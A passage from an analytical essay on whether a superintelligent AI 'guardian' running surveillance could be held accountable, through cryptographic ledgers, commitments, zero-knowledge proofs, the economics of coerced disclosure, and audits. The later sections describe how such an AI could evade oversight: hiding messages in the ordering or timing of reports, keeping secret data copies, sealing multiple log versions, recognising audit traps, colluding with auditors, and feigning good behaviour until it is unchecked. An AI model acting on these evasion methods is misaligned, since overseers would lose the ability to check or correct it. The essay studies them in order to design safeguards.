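| Adding up figures from 1,000 judges through the twelve appeals courts | Under 20 seconds |
| Adding up figures from 300 judges who all compute together | Nearly 8 minutes |
| Making a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Size of a proof | 287 bytes |
| Checking that two commitments have the same content | A few milliseconds |
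| Checking that a commitment matches one of 1,000 others | 338 milliseconds |

There are about 900 federal judges, so this is fast enough for reports published once or twice a year. The tests used random figures and simulated all the courts on one computer, and the 20 seconds don't include the time judges need to send their shares. Harder questions, such as how many judges issued more than ten orders, could take tens of minutes.

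The tested software proves fairly simple facts, for example that the email address in a police request matches the one in a judge's order. Matching one commitment against up to 1,000 others lets the police show that some recent order covers their request without revealing which order it is. This matters because, in a quiet district, even news that a certain judge had approved surveillance might alert criminals.

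### What a public ledger can't record

A ledger contains only what people post, and Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology can force the entries to match what happened. Their design relies partly on the police and the companies watching each other. If the police ask for more than they posted, the company can notice and tell the judge. In 2016 the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. With this system, a company that checked the ledger would presumably have found no valid proof linking a forged order to a judge's entry.

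The mutual checks fail if the police and the company collude, since they can post nothing or post false entries that agree with each other. The only remedy Frankle and colleagues suggest is for judges to check the ledger when evidence gathered this way reaches a trial. A later system, *SAMPL*, can identify which agency or company went beyond a court order, but it too relies on what the participants record.

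Setting up the proof system requires random numbers, and anyone who knows them could later prove false statements. Frankle and colleagues propose that several institutions generate the numbers jointly, so that the system stays safe as long as at least one institution is honest and destroys its part.

An open guardian could use a ledger like this to keep its investigations secret while proving that it followed the rules. But it would need judges to approve its searches and companies to hand over the records. If it approved its own searches and took the records without asking, nobody else could notice a missing entry. At least one of the institutions that set up the proofs would also have to be beyond the guardian's reach.

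Goldwasser and Park (2017), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, designed a system for agencies whose legal authority is classified. An agency can prove that its secret records comply with a secret rule without revealing either. The agency can't back-date a record, and it has to account for deletions.

However, "search anyone at any time" is also a rule, and every search complies with it. So someone the public trusts has to read the secret rule first, as with a guardian's secret list of dangerous materials. Garfinkel describes related work by Joshua Kroll that lets an agency prove, without publishing the details of a procedure, that it is still using the one the public approved and that the procedure is fair in certain formal ways.

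### Promises that a hidden guardian could seal

A hidden guardian could use commitments without telling anyone. Before its first search, it could write down the rules it meant to follow. Every night it could add a log of the day's searches and the reasons for them. It would combine each document with a random number, compute a hash and post the 64-character result anonymously on a public ledger such as Bitcoin's, where it would be meaningless to everyone else. Goldwasser and Park say that a simplified version of their system could run there.

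Twenty years later, the guardian could reveal itself and publish the documents and random numbers. Anyone could then recompute the hashes and confirm that the guardian had written the rules and logs by the dates on the ledger and hadn't changed them since. This would show that it hadn't invented the rules afterwards to excuse what it had done.

People could also compare the logs with other evidence. If the guardian logged that it had copied a supplier's database on a certain night, the supplier's server records from that night might show an unexplained transfer. Finding even one unlogged search would cast doubt on the rest of the logs. A guardian that planned to reveal itself would therefore have some reason to log its searches honestly, though it could still omit any it expected nobody to discover.

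The guardian could also post a hundred sealed versions of each day's log and, twenty years later, open whichever fitted the evidence that had come to light by then. Because it posts anonymously, nobody could find out how many versions there were. Judges in Frankle and colleagues' system normally sign their entries, so a judge who posted a hundred versions of an order would attract attention.

The guardian might also decide never to reveal itself. People can see when a judge is late in opening a sealed order, but nobody would notice if an anonymous hash were never explained. The guardian could reduce this problem by leaving the documents and random numbers with an archive in a sealed package marked for opening in 2050. The archive would then hold the guardian to its promise without knowing that the guardian existed. This would be another exception to step 2 of the argument, provided the guardian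 couldn't take the package back.

None of this protects anyone in the meantime, since a hash on a ledger doesn't stop the guardian from reading someone's diary tonight. Frankle and colleagues call their approach to accountability entirely retrospective, but the public knows about their ledger, so people can spot an invalid proof soon after the police post it and complain while the surveillance is still going on. The home brewer whose equipment the secret guardian wrecked, by contrast, would have to wait twenty years to learn why, and might not live that long.

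## Consent when refusal is held against you

Before touching the equipment, an open guardian could at least ask the home brewer for a proof that the DNA order was harmless. But if the guardian closely watches everyone who declines, the brewer may give the proof only to avoid being watched. The proof would be just as valid, but the brewer may not have consented in any meaningful sense.

The guardian needn't threaten anyone to get this result. It may be enough for it to draw sensible conclusions from silence.

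### How proofs put pressure on the silent

Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller can keep quiet about the number but can't lie. If the seller says there are at least six apples, a rational buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with more would have said so. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes the box is empty.

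Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches a similar result for a salesman who can withhold facts but can't misreport them. If disclosure is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the buyer assumes the worst about it, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

Apple sellers have no great need for privacy, but the same reasoning applies to people. Suppose an insurer has drivers at five levels of risk, with equal numbers at each level. A level 1 driver costs it $100 a year, a level 2 driver $200, and so on up to $500. The insurer can't tell the drivers apart, so it charges everyone the average, $300. Then a free app lets drivers prove their level and pay the price for that level:

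1. Drivers at levels 1 and 2 prove theirs, because they will pay $100 and $200 instead of $300.
2. The silent drivers are now at levels 3, 4 and 5, and their average level is 4. The insurer raises their price to $400, so level 3 drivers, who had nothing to gain before, prove their level too.
3. The average among the silent rises to 4.5 and their price to $450, so level 4 drivers prove theirs.
4. Only level 5 drivers are still silent, and their silence identifies them as surely as a proof would.

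The insurer now knows everyone's level, although nobody had to use the app. Narrower proofs wouldn't have prevented this, because the insurer learned about the level 5 drivers without receiving any proof from them.

Peppet (2011) warned in *Unraveling Privacy* that cheap, checkable personal data would make this common. Some American drivers were already letting their insurer monitor their driving in return for discounts of up to 25%. In the Mexican city of Leon, a company was installing iris scanners to control access to banks, buses and clinics. Convicted criminals had to register, and the company expected everyone else to volunteer. One of its executives said opting out "actually puts more of a flag on you". The paper's abstract describes disclosure as changing "from a consensual to a more coerced decision".

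*Privacy concerns, voluntary disclosure of information, and unraveling* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which workers could pay to reveal how productive they were. Unravelling was frequent, but less so than the theory predicted.

### What stops the process

Unravelling can stop early if proofs cost something. In the insurance example, a driver proves their level only if the saving is larger than the cost. Starting with everyone silent, the process ends at different points:

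| Cost of a proof | Who proves their level | Price for silent drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Levels 1 to 4 | $500 |
| $60 | Levels 1 to 3 | $450 |
| $120 | Levels 1 and 2 | $400 |
| $300 | Nobody | $300 |

If the proof costs $120, level 2 drivers pay $320 in total, including $200 for insurance. They paid $300 before the app existed, but would now pay $400 without the proof. They therefore choose to prove their level, though they would have been better off if nobody could. Using a related model in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, Jovanovic (1982) concludes that sellers disclose more than is best for society, and that governments should subsidise those who sell without disclosing.

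A guardian that assumes the worst about silent people will get more proofs than one that assumes they are average. If the insurer had treated silent drivers as level 5 from the start, level 3 drivers would have saved $200 by proving their level, so they would have done it even at a cost of $120.

A law could also forbid the insurer to infer anything from silence, so that silent drivers still pay $300. Level 1 and 2 drivers could then claim their discounts, and level 3 drivers would feel no new pressure, but the insurer would lose an average of $100 on each silent driver. A stricter law could forbid the insurer to use the proofs at all, and then nobody would have a reason to give one.

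Peppet thinks rules against using information are the most promising. Rules against asking for it usually fail, because people with good news volunteer it. Rules against disclosing it can work in special cases, such as the ban on banks publicising the results of their official examinations, but are hard to impose on individuals. The United States adopted a rule against use in 2008, when it barred health insurers from basing decisions on genetic information. American judges likewise tell juries not to infer guilt from a defendant's silence.

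Such a rule would be harder to enforce against a guardian. A court can compare an insurer's prices with the law, but people who hadn't answered might never find out if a guardian watched them more closely.

Making the proof impossible is a more reliable protection. Voters leave the polling station without evidence of how they voted, so nobody can hold a refusal to show it against them. Peppet mentions a proposal for presidents to keep encrypted diaries that even they couldn't open. The public could then infer nothing from a president's failure to release one.

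Digital credentials make more facts provable, so a person who could once have denied a sensitive fact, or claimed to have no way of showing it, loses that option. According to *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (2023), this greater provability is one of the main reasons some digital-rights activists, including members of Germany's Chaos Computer Club, resist digital wallets.

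### "Refusal is a confession"

Unravelling is a prediction that watchers will interpret silence as guilt. A stronger claim, from the 2026 debate about verifying AI, is that they are often right to do so. An organisation may refuse to provide evidence because the evidence would expose a legitimate secret, such as a business plan or the name of an informant. On this view, "refusal is a confession" once a tool can check the claim without exposing any such secret, because the organisation no longer has that excuse.

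The argument that refusing verification is grounds for suspicion applies to governments, companies and AI systems. It expressly excludes people, who have a right to privacy that machines and institutions lack. A cloud company, for example, would become suspect if it refused to let a trusted device check its claim that it doesn't train AI on customers' files. Another example is the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which offered no proof of reserves before it collapsed. An organisation also becomes suspect if it won't help build a verification tool that doesn't exist yet.

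This presumption seems reasonable for a powerful institution that could easily comply. It is weaker when the institution has another reason to refuse, and somebody has to decide which reasons count. A government may consider the number of people it is watching a legitimate secret, while its critics think they are entitled to know it. If the guardian decides, it can declare any secret illegitimate and then treat the refusal as evidence of guilt.

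The line between institutions and people isn't clear either. If the home brewer registers a company, a proof about the company's orders is still a proof about the brewer.

The tool may also leak, or the prover may reasonably fear that it does. Sandia's reviewers worried that the neutron test for warheads could reveal parts of the design even if everyone followed the rules. A state that shared this worry might refuse to test a genuine warhead. Digital tools raise similar doubts. Brave's *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification* calls many zero-knowledge proposals fragile, and EFF reports that people have found ways to game and hack recent age checks based on them. No suitable tool exists yet for some claims in the debate, such as claims about what a large AI company left out of its training data.

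Some people stay silent because they can't produce the proof. EFF points out that mandatory online age checks shut out people who can't obtain an ID. The seller in the apple example might not know how many apples are in the box, and Peppet notes that such a seller can't prove their ignorance. A brewer who bought chemicals years ago and lost the receipts can't easily prove that no better evidence exists.

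As with a filter's false alarms, this matters most when guilt is rare. Suppose a guardian asks a million hobbyists for a proof about their orders. Ten of them are making pathogens, and all ten refuse. If 2% of the innocent hobbyists also fail to answer, because of lost records, broken phones or principle, that adds about 20,000 people, and only about one in 2,000 of those who fail to answer is guilty. For even half of them to be guilty, no more than ten innocent people in the million could fail to answer.

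The silent group might even contain nobody dangerous, since people who obtained their ingredients secretly can still prove that their declared orders were harmless.

The argument does apply to the guardian, because a guardian is a machine. If an open guardian refused a check that would expose none of its legitimate secrets, people would have good reason to be suspicious. A hidden guardian never has to refuse, because nobody can ask it to submit to a check.

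### A watcher that nobody can refuse

A driver whose insurer raises the price may be able to find another insurer, but nobody can switch to another guardian. The guardian could tell the brewer that it will read the messages of anyone who doesn't provide a proof.

Whether the guardian's request for a proof is an offer or a threat depends on what the guardian would otherwise have done. If it would have read everyone's messages, the proof gives the brewer a more private alternative. If it would have left the brewer alone, the request leaves the brewer worse off. An open guardian that demands proofs may therefore be better for privacy than a hidden one that reads everything, and still be much worse than no guardian.

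A powerful watcher also has less need to reward people for good news, and that reward drives unravelling. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies cases in which full disclosure gains a person nothing. For example, if a buyer proves that a product is worth exactly $40 to them, a monopolist who makes take-it-or-leave-it offers will charge $40, leaving the buyer no better off than if they hadn't bought it.

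Revealing less can be better for the buyer. If the monopolist knows only that buyers' values range evenly from $0 to $100, and the product costs nothing to make, the most profitable price is $50. The buyer in the example, who values the product at $40, won't pay that. If everyone whose value is $50 or less proves only that, the most profitable price for them falls to $25, and the buyer gains $15. Ali and colleagues show that games of this kind can end in full disclosure, partial disclosure or none.

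A laboratory facing a guardian might be in a similar position. If it proved exactly how much inspection it could tolerate before shutting down, a guardian that wanted as much inspection as possible could impose that amount. The laboratory would do better to prove only that its orders were safe. But a guardian with overwhelming power could reject that proof and demand the full records, so the laboratory can limit what it reveals only if the guardian accepts the limit or someone else can enforce it.

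People may also keep quiet because they don't know what the watcher is looking for. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) makes the case for saying nothing when an audience's preferences are uncertain. An open guardian with a secret list of dangerous materials creates this uncertainty. The brewer may not know whether a fermenter looks harmless or suspicious, and so may not mention it, in which case the guardian would be wrong to infer much from the silence.

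A hidden guardian doesn't pressure people to cooperate, because it looks without asking them. People who don't know about it don't worry about how it interprets their silence, and they never produce proofs they would rather have withheld. Coerced cooperation is therefore a drawback of openness, and anyone who prefers an open guardian has to weigh it against the extra searching a hidden one would do.

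### Cheap proofs and more questions

When checking someone's records takes an afternoon, a watcher has a reason to check only when it matters, and quick proofs remove that reason. EFF points out that zero-knowledge proofs don't stop a verifier from asking for too much or too often. Someone who now shows a physical ID two or three times a week might have to prove their age to several websites and apps every day.

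Because simple proofs take only milliseconds, a guardian could request them from the brewer's phone all day, covering orders, travel and electricity use, without the brewer noticing. Together, the proofs could reveal much of the brewer's life.

Each new question also gives innocent people another chance to fail. Those who can't answer one, perhaps because they have no bank account or recent phone, would tend to fail others too, so they would face suspicion repeatedly.

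Peppet expects demands for disclosure to grow in small steps, each with a good reason. Monitoring drivers' blood alcohol, for instance, would reduce drunk driving. People who object to any one step have trouble explaining the harm, because it comes from the steps combined. A guardian could easily do the same, adding a question after each near miss and rarely finding a good time to remove one. To avoid this, an open guardian could agree to a fixed number of questions a year, so that each new one had to replace an old one.

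### Demands that people can see

The best defense of an open guardian is that people can fight a demand they know about. Peppet found that American legislators had often acted quickly against visible demands. California, New York and Connecticut responded soon after customers began to complain about tracking devices in rental cars. Several states banned employers from requiring implanted identity chips before employers had tried them. Campaigners had much less success against companies that quietly compiled profiles of consumers, partly because the harm seemed abstract.

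People can also bargain over a known demand. Laboratories might agree to give a monthly proof about their orders if the guardian stopped reading their email. A hidden guardian might decide on the same exchange alone, but the laboratories couldn't ask for better terms or complain if it broke them.

They can also refuse publicly and explain why. If thousands of brewers announce that they won't answer because they consider the question unfair, one brewer's silence no longer suggests guilt. Something like this may have happened with the SAT, an American college entrance test. Peppet describes a study of about 3,000 applicants who could choose whether to report their scores. Those with the highest scores reported them, but women and African Americans were more likely to withhold reasonably good scores. The researchers suggested that an informal norm had developed against a test many considered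 biased.

But a collective refusal is hard to sustain, because the people with the best evidence gain the most by disclosing it. If all the drivers in the example agreed to stay silent, a level 1 driver could still save $200 by using the free app. Peppet expects such people, who are often affluent and educated, to oppose laws that limit disclosure. The conflict would then be mainly between groups of citizens rather than between citizens and the watcher.

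The reply is weaker still if the guardian has overwhelming power. Rental companies obey state law because the state can punish them, but nobody could punish Tegmark's dictator. Public protest is useful against a guardian only if the guardian is willing to change its demands or other people still control something it needs.

### Individual consent and collective authorisation

Asking each person to consent wouldn't solve the problem, because one person's choice affects everyone else. When level 1 and 2 drivers prove their levels, the price rises for level 3 drivers, even though they haven't agreed to anything. *Privacy's Trust Gap* criticises treating privacy as a matter of personal choice, as if people's choices didn't affect one another.

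Some legitimate demands don't require individual consent. Tax inspectors don't need each taxpayer's agreement, because a legislature has authorised the tax, courts hear appeals, and voters can change the law. A law could authorise a guardian's questions in the same way. It could also decide things that no individual brewer can, such as how many questions the guardian may ask, what it may conclude from silence, and what other evidence it must accept from people who can't produce a proof.

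A majority may still authorise an unfair demand. Most voters might be able to provide the proofs easily and have little sympathy for people without documents. A majority's approval can make a demand legitimate without making each person's cooperation voluntary, so people burdened by the demand would still need a right to appeal.

A state that belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention can't refuse a short-notice inspection, but it chose to join and can leave. A laboratory in that state made no such choice, and if the government is a dictatorship, its citizens didn't authorise the treaty either. If a guardian intended to carry out the same searches whether or not states signed a treaty with it, their agreement wouldn't count as authorisation.

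Even a hidden guardian could have some authorisation. Voters already allow police to work undercover without knowing who the officers are, and a legislature could pass a law permitting a guardian without revealing whether one existed. People could then debate the rules in advance, though they couldn't tell whether any guardian was obeying them. A guardian that also hid from the legislature couldn't claim that anyone had agreed to its searches.

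## Whether an open guardian could prove that it looks no further

Suppose a legislature authorises an open guardian to search DNA orders for dangerous sequences and forbids it to look at anything else. The guardian publishes its search program and proves every night that the program ran correctly on that day's orders. Even if all the proofs are valid, people can't tell from them whether the guardian also reads their messages.

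### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows that somebody carried out a stated computation. To know that the guardian obeyed the law, people would also have to know that it ran no other search, kept no copy of the orders and had no undeclared sensors.

Suppose one guardian runs only the published program, while a second runs it too but also copies the orders to a machine in another building and searches them for the names of its critics. Both can send the public the same nightly proofs and answer any challenge about the published program, so a check that uses only those messages cannot distinguish them, however good the mathematics is. Warhead inspectors have the same problem with a warhead hidden in a tunnel. Here the guardian is in the host's position, and everyone else is in the inspector's.

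Auditors can sometimes get around this by using up a resource. Suppose they want to know that a machine has kept no copy of yesterday's orders, and they are certain it can store exactly 1,000 terabytes. They send it 1,000 terabytes of random numbers and later ask for them all back. Even a superintelligence can't compress random numbers, so a machine that returns them correctly had no room left for the orders. Auditors could similarly use up the guardian's computing power by giving its chips so much declared work that they have no time for anything else.

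But the auditors have to know how much storage and how many chips the guardian has, and that the machine isn't passing the random numbers to another one. They can't learn that by calculation, so they have to inspect the buildings and cables. A secret copy could also be much smaller than a warhead. A megabyte of text about each of 8 billion people comes to 8,000 terabytes, which fits on fewer than 300 hard drives of 30 terabytes each.

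### Drexler's boundary

Drexler's *Security without Dystopia* comes closest to a design for an open guardian. It describes a system for detecting plans for hijackings, bombs or bioterrorism without mass surveillance:

1. AI systems work inside a secure boundary, where they have access to rich data and can follow any clue.
2. They can report only specific threats to the people outside.
3. Human investigators can ask a limited number of questions, each about a particular case.
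4. Substantial evidence of a serious threat unlocks more information, much as a subpoena would.

Sensitive steps can require several parties to agree, each holding a separate key, and overseers can withdraw access if someone abuses it.

The boundary restricts the people outside it, while the AI inside can read everything. If the guardian is that AI, the limit on questions protects people from officials but not from the guardian. The limit would apply to the guardian too if it took the investigators' place outside and a simpler program that it doesn't control did the searching. This arrangement is better for privacy, but the simpler program may miss clues the guardian would have noticed.

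A guardian inside the boundary could also hide messages in its reports. A list of ten suspects can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so the order alone can carry more than 21 bits of information. Two such lists could identify any person on Earth to an accomplice. The rules could require alphabetical order, but a superintelligence could probably hide messages another way, such as in the timing of its reports.

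Drexler doesn't specify who would run the boundary, who would hold the keys or how many questions investigators could ask. He lists complexity, reliability and trust as challenges, and suggests that openness about how the system works would help parties rely on it even if they distrust each other. He doesn't explain how outsiders would know that the AI has no other way to get data out.

### Bostrom's tags and Nielsen's guarantees

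Bostrom (2019) imagines a much more intrusive system in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom worries that someone may discover an easy way to cause mass destruction, so that states would have to stop every individual who tried it. Everybody would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings as they arrive and send anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who could question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of its economic output.

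To protect privacy, the system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation, while software and human overseers watch the officers for abuse. But these protections begin only after the tag has recorded everything. Wearers know about the tag but can't check whether the system keeps an unblurred copy. Relying on overseers also raises again the problem of who oversees them. Bostrom doesn't say who would hold the keys to the encrypted recordings or how wearers could challenge the definition of "suspicious".

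Bostrom uses the vignette to show what very intensive surveillance could look like, without judging whether the benefits would outweigh the harms. He concedes that such a system could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen asks whether a surveillance system could prevent catastrophes while guaranteeing at least as much liberty as people have today. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance". "Provable" here means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He doesn't think a strict proof is possible, because the claim is about the real world. The example of the two guardians supports his view.

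Nielsen leaves the design to later work but sees plenty of room for improvement. Most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight, rarely divide the work among parties with different motives, and often face no effective competition.

More than two years later, in *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) still thought such a system was impossible "with current understanding". Nielsen wants technology or the laws of nature to enforce the limits, because a trusted authority is a single point of failure. The essay describes physical zero-knowledge proofs as promising for nuclear inspections, and homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting them, as promising for screening DNA orders. Both tools limit what a watcher learns through a known channel, but they can't show that the watcher has no other channel. Nielsen also only partly defines "beneficial". It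 would include many kinds of privacy and the freedom to develop most science and technology, but somebody would have to decide which kinds.

### Which secrets survive unlimited computing power

Even for the known channel, a limit has to withstand a guardian far better at mathematics than the limit's designers. Some cryptographic guarantees hold however much computing power the other side has, but others hold only because nobody knows how to solve a certain problem quickly.

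Zero-knowledge proofs come in both kinds. In a perfect zero-knowledge proof, the simulator's transcripts follow exactly the same pattern as real ones, so nobody can tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. In a statistical one, the patterns differ too little to matter. In a computational one, the difference may be large, but nobody knows how to detect it in a reasonable time, though a superintelligence might find a way.

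Perfect zero knowledge limits only what the conversation reveals, though. In the Schnorr example, the prover's secret was 7 and the public number was 2^7 = 13 (mod 23). The conversation reveals nothing more about the 7, but a guardian able to find exponents quickly could calculate it from the 13 alone.

A sealed envelope can be safer. In the public tender example, the firm sealed a number w by choosing a random r and computing c = 2^w × 16^r (mod 23). If c is 2, the envelope could contain 6 (with r = 7), 3 (with r = 5) or 0 (with r = 3). Each of the eleven possible values of w fits with exactly one r. A guardian with unlimited computing power could list all eleven pairs and still not know which one the firm had used.

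However, anyone who discovers that 16 = 2^4 can open their own envelope as whichever number they like. No envelope can both hide its number and prevent it from being changed when someone has enough computing power. If every number fits, that person can find the r for any of them and so change the contents, and if only one number fits, they can find out what it is.

The best choice therefore depends on who is sealing. When people prove something to the guardian, they should use envelopes that any number fits, because the guardian can't read these and people probably can't cheat with them. When the guardian seals a log of its searches, it should use an envelope that only one entry fits, so that it can't change the entry later. The guardian's secrets would then depend on a hard problem, but people are less able to solve it than the guardian is.

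Auditors should also choose their challenges live and at random, so that the guardian can't calculate them in advance. With Fiat and Shamir's hashed proofs, a guardian with enough computing power could keep trying in private until a false proof passed.

The tools differ a great deal in what would happen if a guardian could solve the problems that cryptographers consider hard:

| Tool | What protects it | What happens |
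|---|---|---|
| Figures split into shares, as among the chemical suppliers | The guardian lacks at least one share | The figures stay secret |
| Envelopes that any number fits | Every number is possible | The contents stay secret, but the guardian can change what it has sealed itself |
| Preloaded bubble detectors for warheads | Random noise in the preload | The design stays secret if the host follows the rules |
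| Encrypted phone records, as in the Bandits protocol | The difficulty of finding exponents | The guardian can read every record it has a copy of |
| Signed reports from enclaves | The difficulty of forging signatures | The guardian can sign false reports |

The stronger tools can also fail. If the suppliers send their shares over the internet with ordinary encryption, a guardian could record all the traffic, decrypt it and add up the shares to recover the figures. The suppliers could avoid this by exchanging drives in person, but they would still need computers to split the figures, and a guardian that had broken into those computers could read the figures before they were split.

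### What AI had done to cryptography by December 2026

By late 2026 AI systems were already finding weaknesses in this kind of mathematics. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that agents working with cryptographers had found easier ways to forge signatures and break keys in an old form of RSA, a widely used system for encryption and signatures. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure.

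Later that month, Anthropic published an attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two newer standards for post-quantum cryptography. This kind of cryptography is designed to withstand quantum computers, which could solve some problems far faster than ordinary computers. Both standards rely on problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, the attack shows that the standards' security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly with their size than experts had believed.

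The attack is far from practical. It needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has yet. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that breaking even the weakest versions of the standards this way would take far more than 2^1000 operations. The best earlier attacks need much less computing and are also impractical. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and some of its results strengthened the case for encryption based on unstructured lattices.

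A more serious warning came on 2 December, when the NSA urged operators of national security systems to switch to post-quantum cryptography immediately. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that put existing systems at risk. The NSA didn't name the affected algorithms. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the post-quantum standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency called the discovery valid, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*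 (Constantin, 2026).

Outsiders had to guess which systems were weak. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Neither company has confirmed this. If Valsorda is right, this matters greatly for structured transparency, because Schnorr proofs and ElGamal encryption commonly use curves of that size.

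Designers can replace a weak algorithm, and CIRG recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break all of them. But upgrades don't protect records that someone has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later, and a guardian could likewise keep the encrypted records entrusted to it and decrypt them later.

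The companies told the government what they had found. A guardian that found a similar weakness could keep quiet and read the data, while everyone else went on trusting the encryption. So the lack of a published attack is weak evidence that a superintelligence doesn't have one.

### What a true answer gives away

The guardian learns from even a perfect proof that the claim is true, and it can combine that with everything else it knows. Suppose it can tell from a parcel's weight that the home brewer ordered one of two DNA kits, only one of which contains a listed sequence. If the brewer proves that the order contains nothing on the list, the guardian knows which kit the brewer bought. A guardian that hadn't seen the parcel would have learned less from the same proof.

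*Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, an online essay, describes how much an intelligent observer can infer from information that seems harmless. Standard cameras can measure someone's heartbeat from slight changes in the colour of their face. In 2018 researchers trained a neural network to guess people's sexual orientation from dating photos. It guessed correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human judges and 50% for chance, though critics argued that it mostly picked up on styling. According to a comment below the essay, the writer Kelsey Piper found that Claude Opus 4.7 could reliably identify her as the author of text she hadn't published.

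Such inferences don't always take great intelligence, though a superintelligence could make them about everyone at once. Another commenter describes a student game in which players found and "killed" assigned targets with toy weapons. The commenter learned a target's name at nine in the morning, found on Facebook what she was studying, looked up the course timetable and was waiting outside her lecture hall by ten.

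People can make some inferences harder. For example, a writer could disguise their style by asking an AI model to paraphrase the text. Limiting the number of questions also helps. However clever the guardian is, twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most about a million possibilities. But the limit applies only to what the guardian learns from the answers, and other information may already have narrowed the possibilities to two.

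The essay suggests that societies can respond to newly visible facts by accepting them, by acting against the people concerned, or by pretending not to know. An open guardian could promise to pretend not to know. If it worked out that someone had a secret illness, it would treat them as though it didn't know. Outsiders could check some of its actions for signs that it was breaking this promise, but they couldn't check what it knew.

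### Checks that don't rely on the guardian's word

The safest way to ensure that a guardian has no copy of a record is never to give it one. If the DNA companies keep their orders and answer only agreed questions, they know exactly what they have sent. The public then doesn't need to search every disk the guardian owns for copies of those orders, provided the guardian hasn't broken into the companies. This doesn't protect facts the guardian can observe for itself, such as who visits a laboratory.

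Where records have to leave their owners, people other than the guardian can hold some of the keys and look after the hardware. As with the phone records and the enclaves, this limits the guardian only if it can't take the keys or tamper with the machines. The key holders also need to be able to refuse requests. A court that holds a key but has to rule on ten thousand requests a day may in practice approve them all.

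Inspectors could examine the guardian's buildings. They could count its chips, compare its electricity use with its declared work, and put recording gateways like those of Cankaya and colleagues on its cables. This would make a large secret search harder to run in a declared data centre, but not in an undeclared one. The inspectors would also need instruments the guardian hadn't corrupted, so they should probably build their own, even if the guardian offered better ones.

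The public could also set traps. Auditors might invent a laboratory and plant a suspicious order from it in a database the guardian has promised not to read. If the guardian investigates the laboratory, it has broken its promise. If a guardian that was secretly reading the database would react to one trap in ten, thirty independent traps would have about a 96% chance of catching it. But a superintelligence might recognise the traps or, like the British codebreakers, act on what it had read only when it had a plausible cover story.

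Other AIs might be better auditors than people. They could search the guardian's code for hidden functions, look for data leaking through its reports and test the cryptography it recommends. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in 2026, which gives some reason for optimism. A guardian that kept such a weakness secret would risk another AI finding it and telling people.

An auditor AI that needs to see everything the guardian sees would give people a second watcher to worry about. It might also collude with the guardian, and people might not understand either system well enough to notice. Using several auditors with different developers and conflicting interests would make collusion harder, and dividing the guardian's work among them could limit what each one sees. But auditors that are copies of one model, or that were trained in much the same way, might all miss the same problem.

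### Strong enough to protect, strong enough to cheat

The abilities that make a guardian useful would also help it get around these checks. To stop a state from secretly building a bioweapon, it may have to find hidden laboratories, break into well-defended computers and see through careful deception. A guardian that can do all this could probably also hide a data centre of its own, steal a court's key and deceive its inspectors. Weakening the guardian until it can't evade the checks may also leave it unable to stop the state.

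How serious this is depends on the danger the guardian guards against. A guardian that searches the orders of a few hundred suppliers might catch an amateur making a pathogen, and it wouldn't need to outwit every government and every other AI to do so. Such a guardian could be much weaker than its auditors and still do its job. A guardian like Tegmark's Gatekeeper, which is meant to stop rival superintelligences, is harder to check, because any AI able to audit it properly might be one of those rivals.

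People might separate what a guardian can work out from what it can do. It could be brilliant at analysing evidence but have no sensors, robots or internet connection of its own, so it would depend on others for every record and every arrest. Drexler's boundary would do roughly this to an AI inside it. The guardian would still have to persuade people to act, and a superintelligence might be very persuasive. It would also miss threats that nobody had given it evidence about.

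People could set up the checks while the guardian was still weak, and give it access to more records only after the checks had worked for some time. A patient guardian could behave well until it no longer needed their permission. But if it were open, it might have to ask for changes before then, such as moving its computers out of the inspectors' reach or shutting down a rival auditor, and those requests would warn people while they could still refuse.
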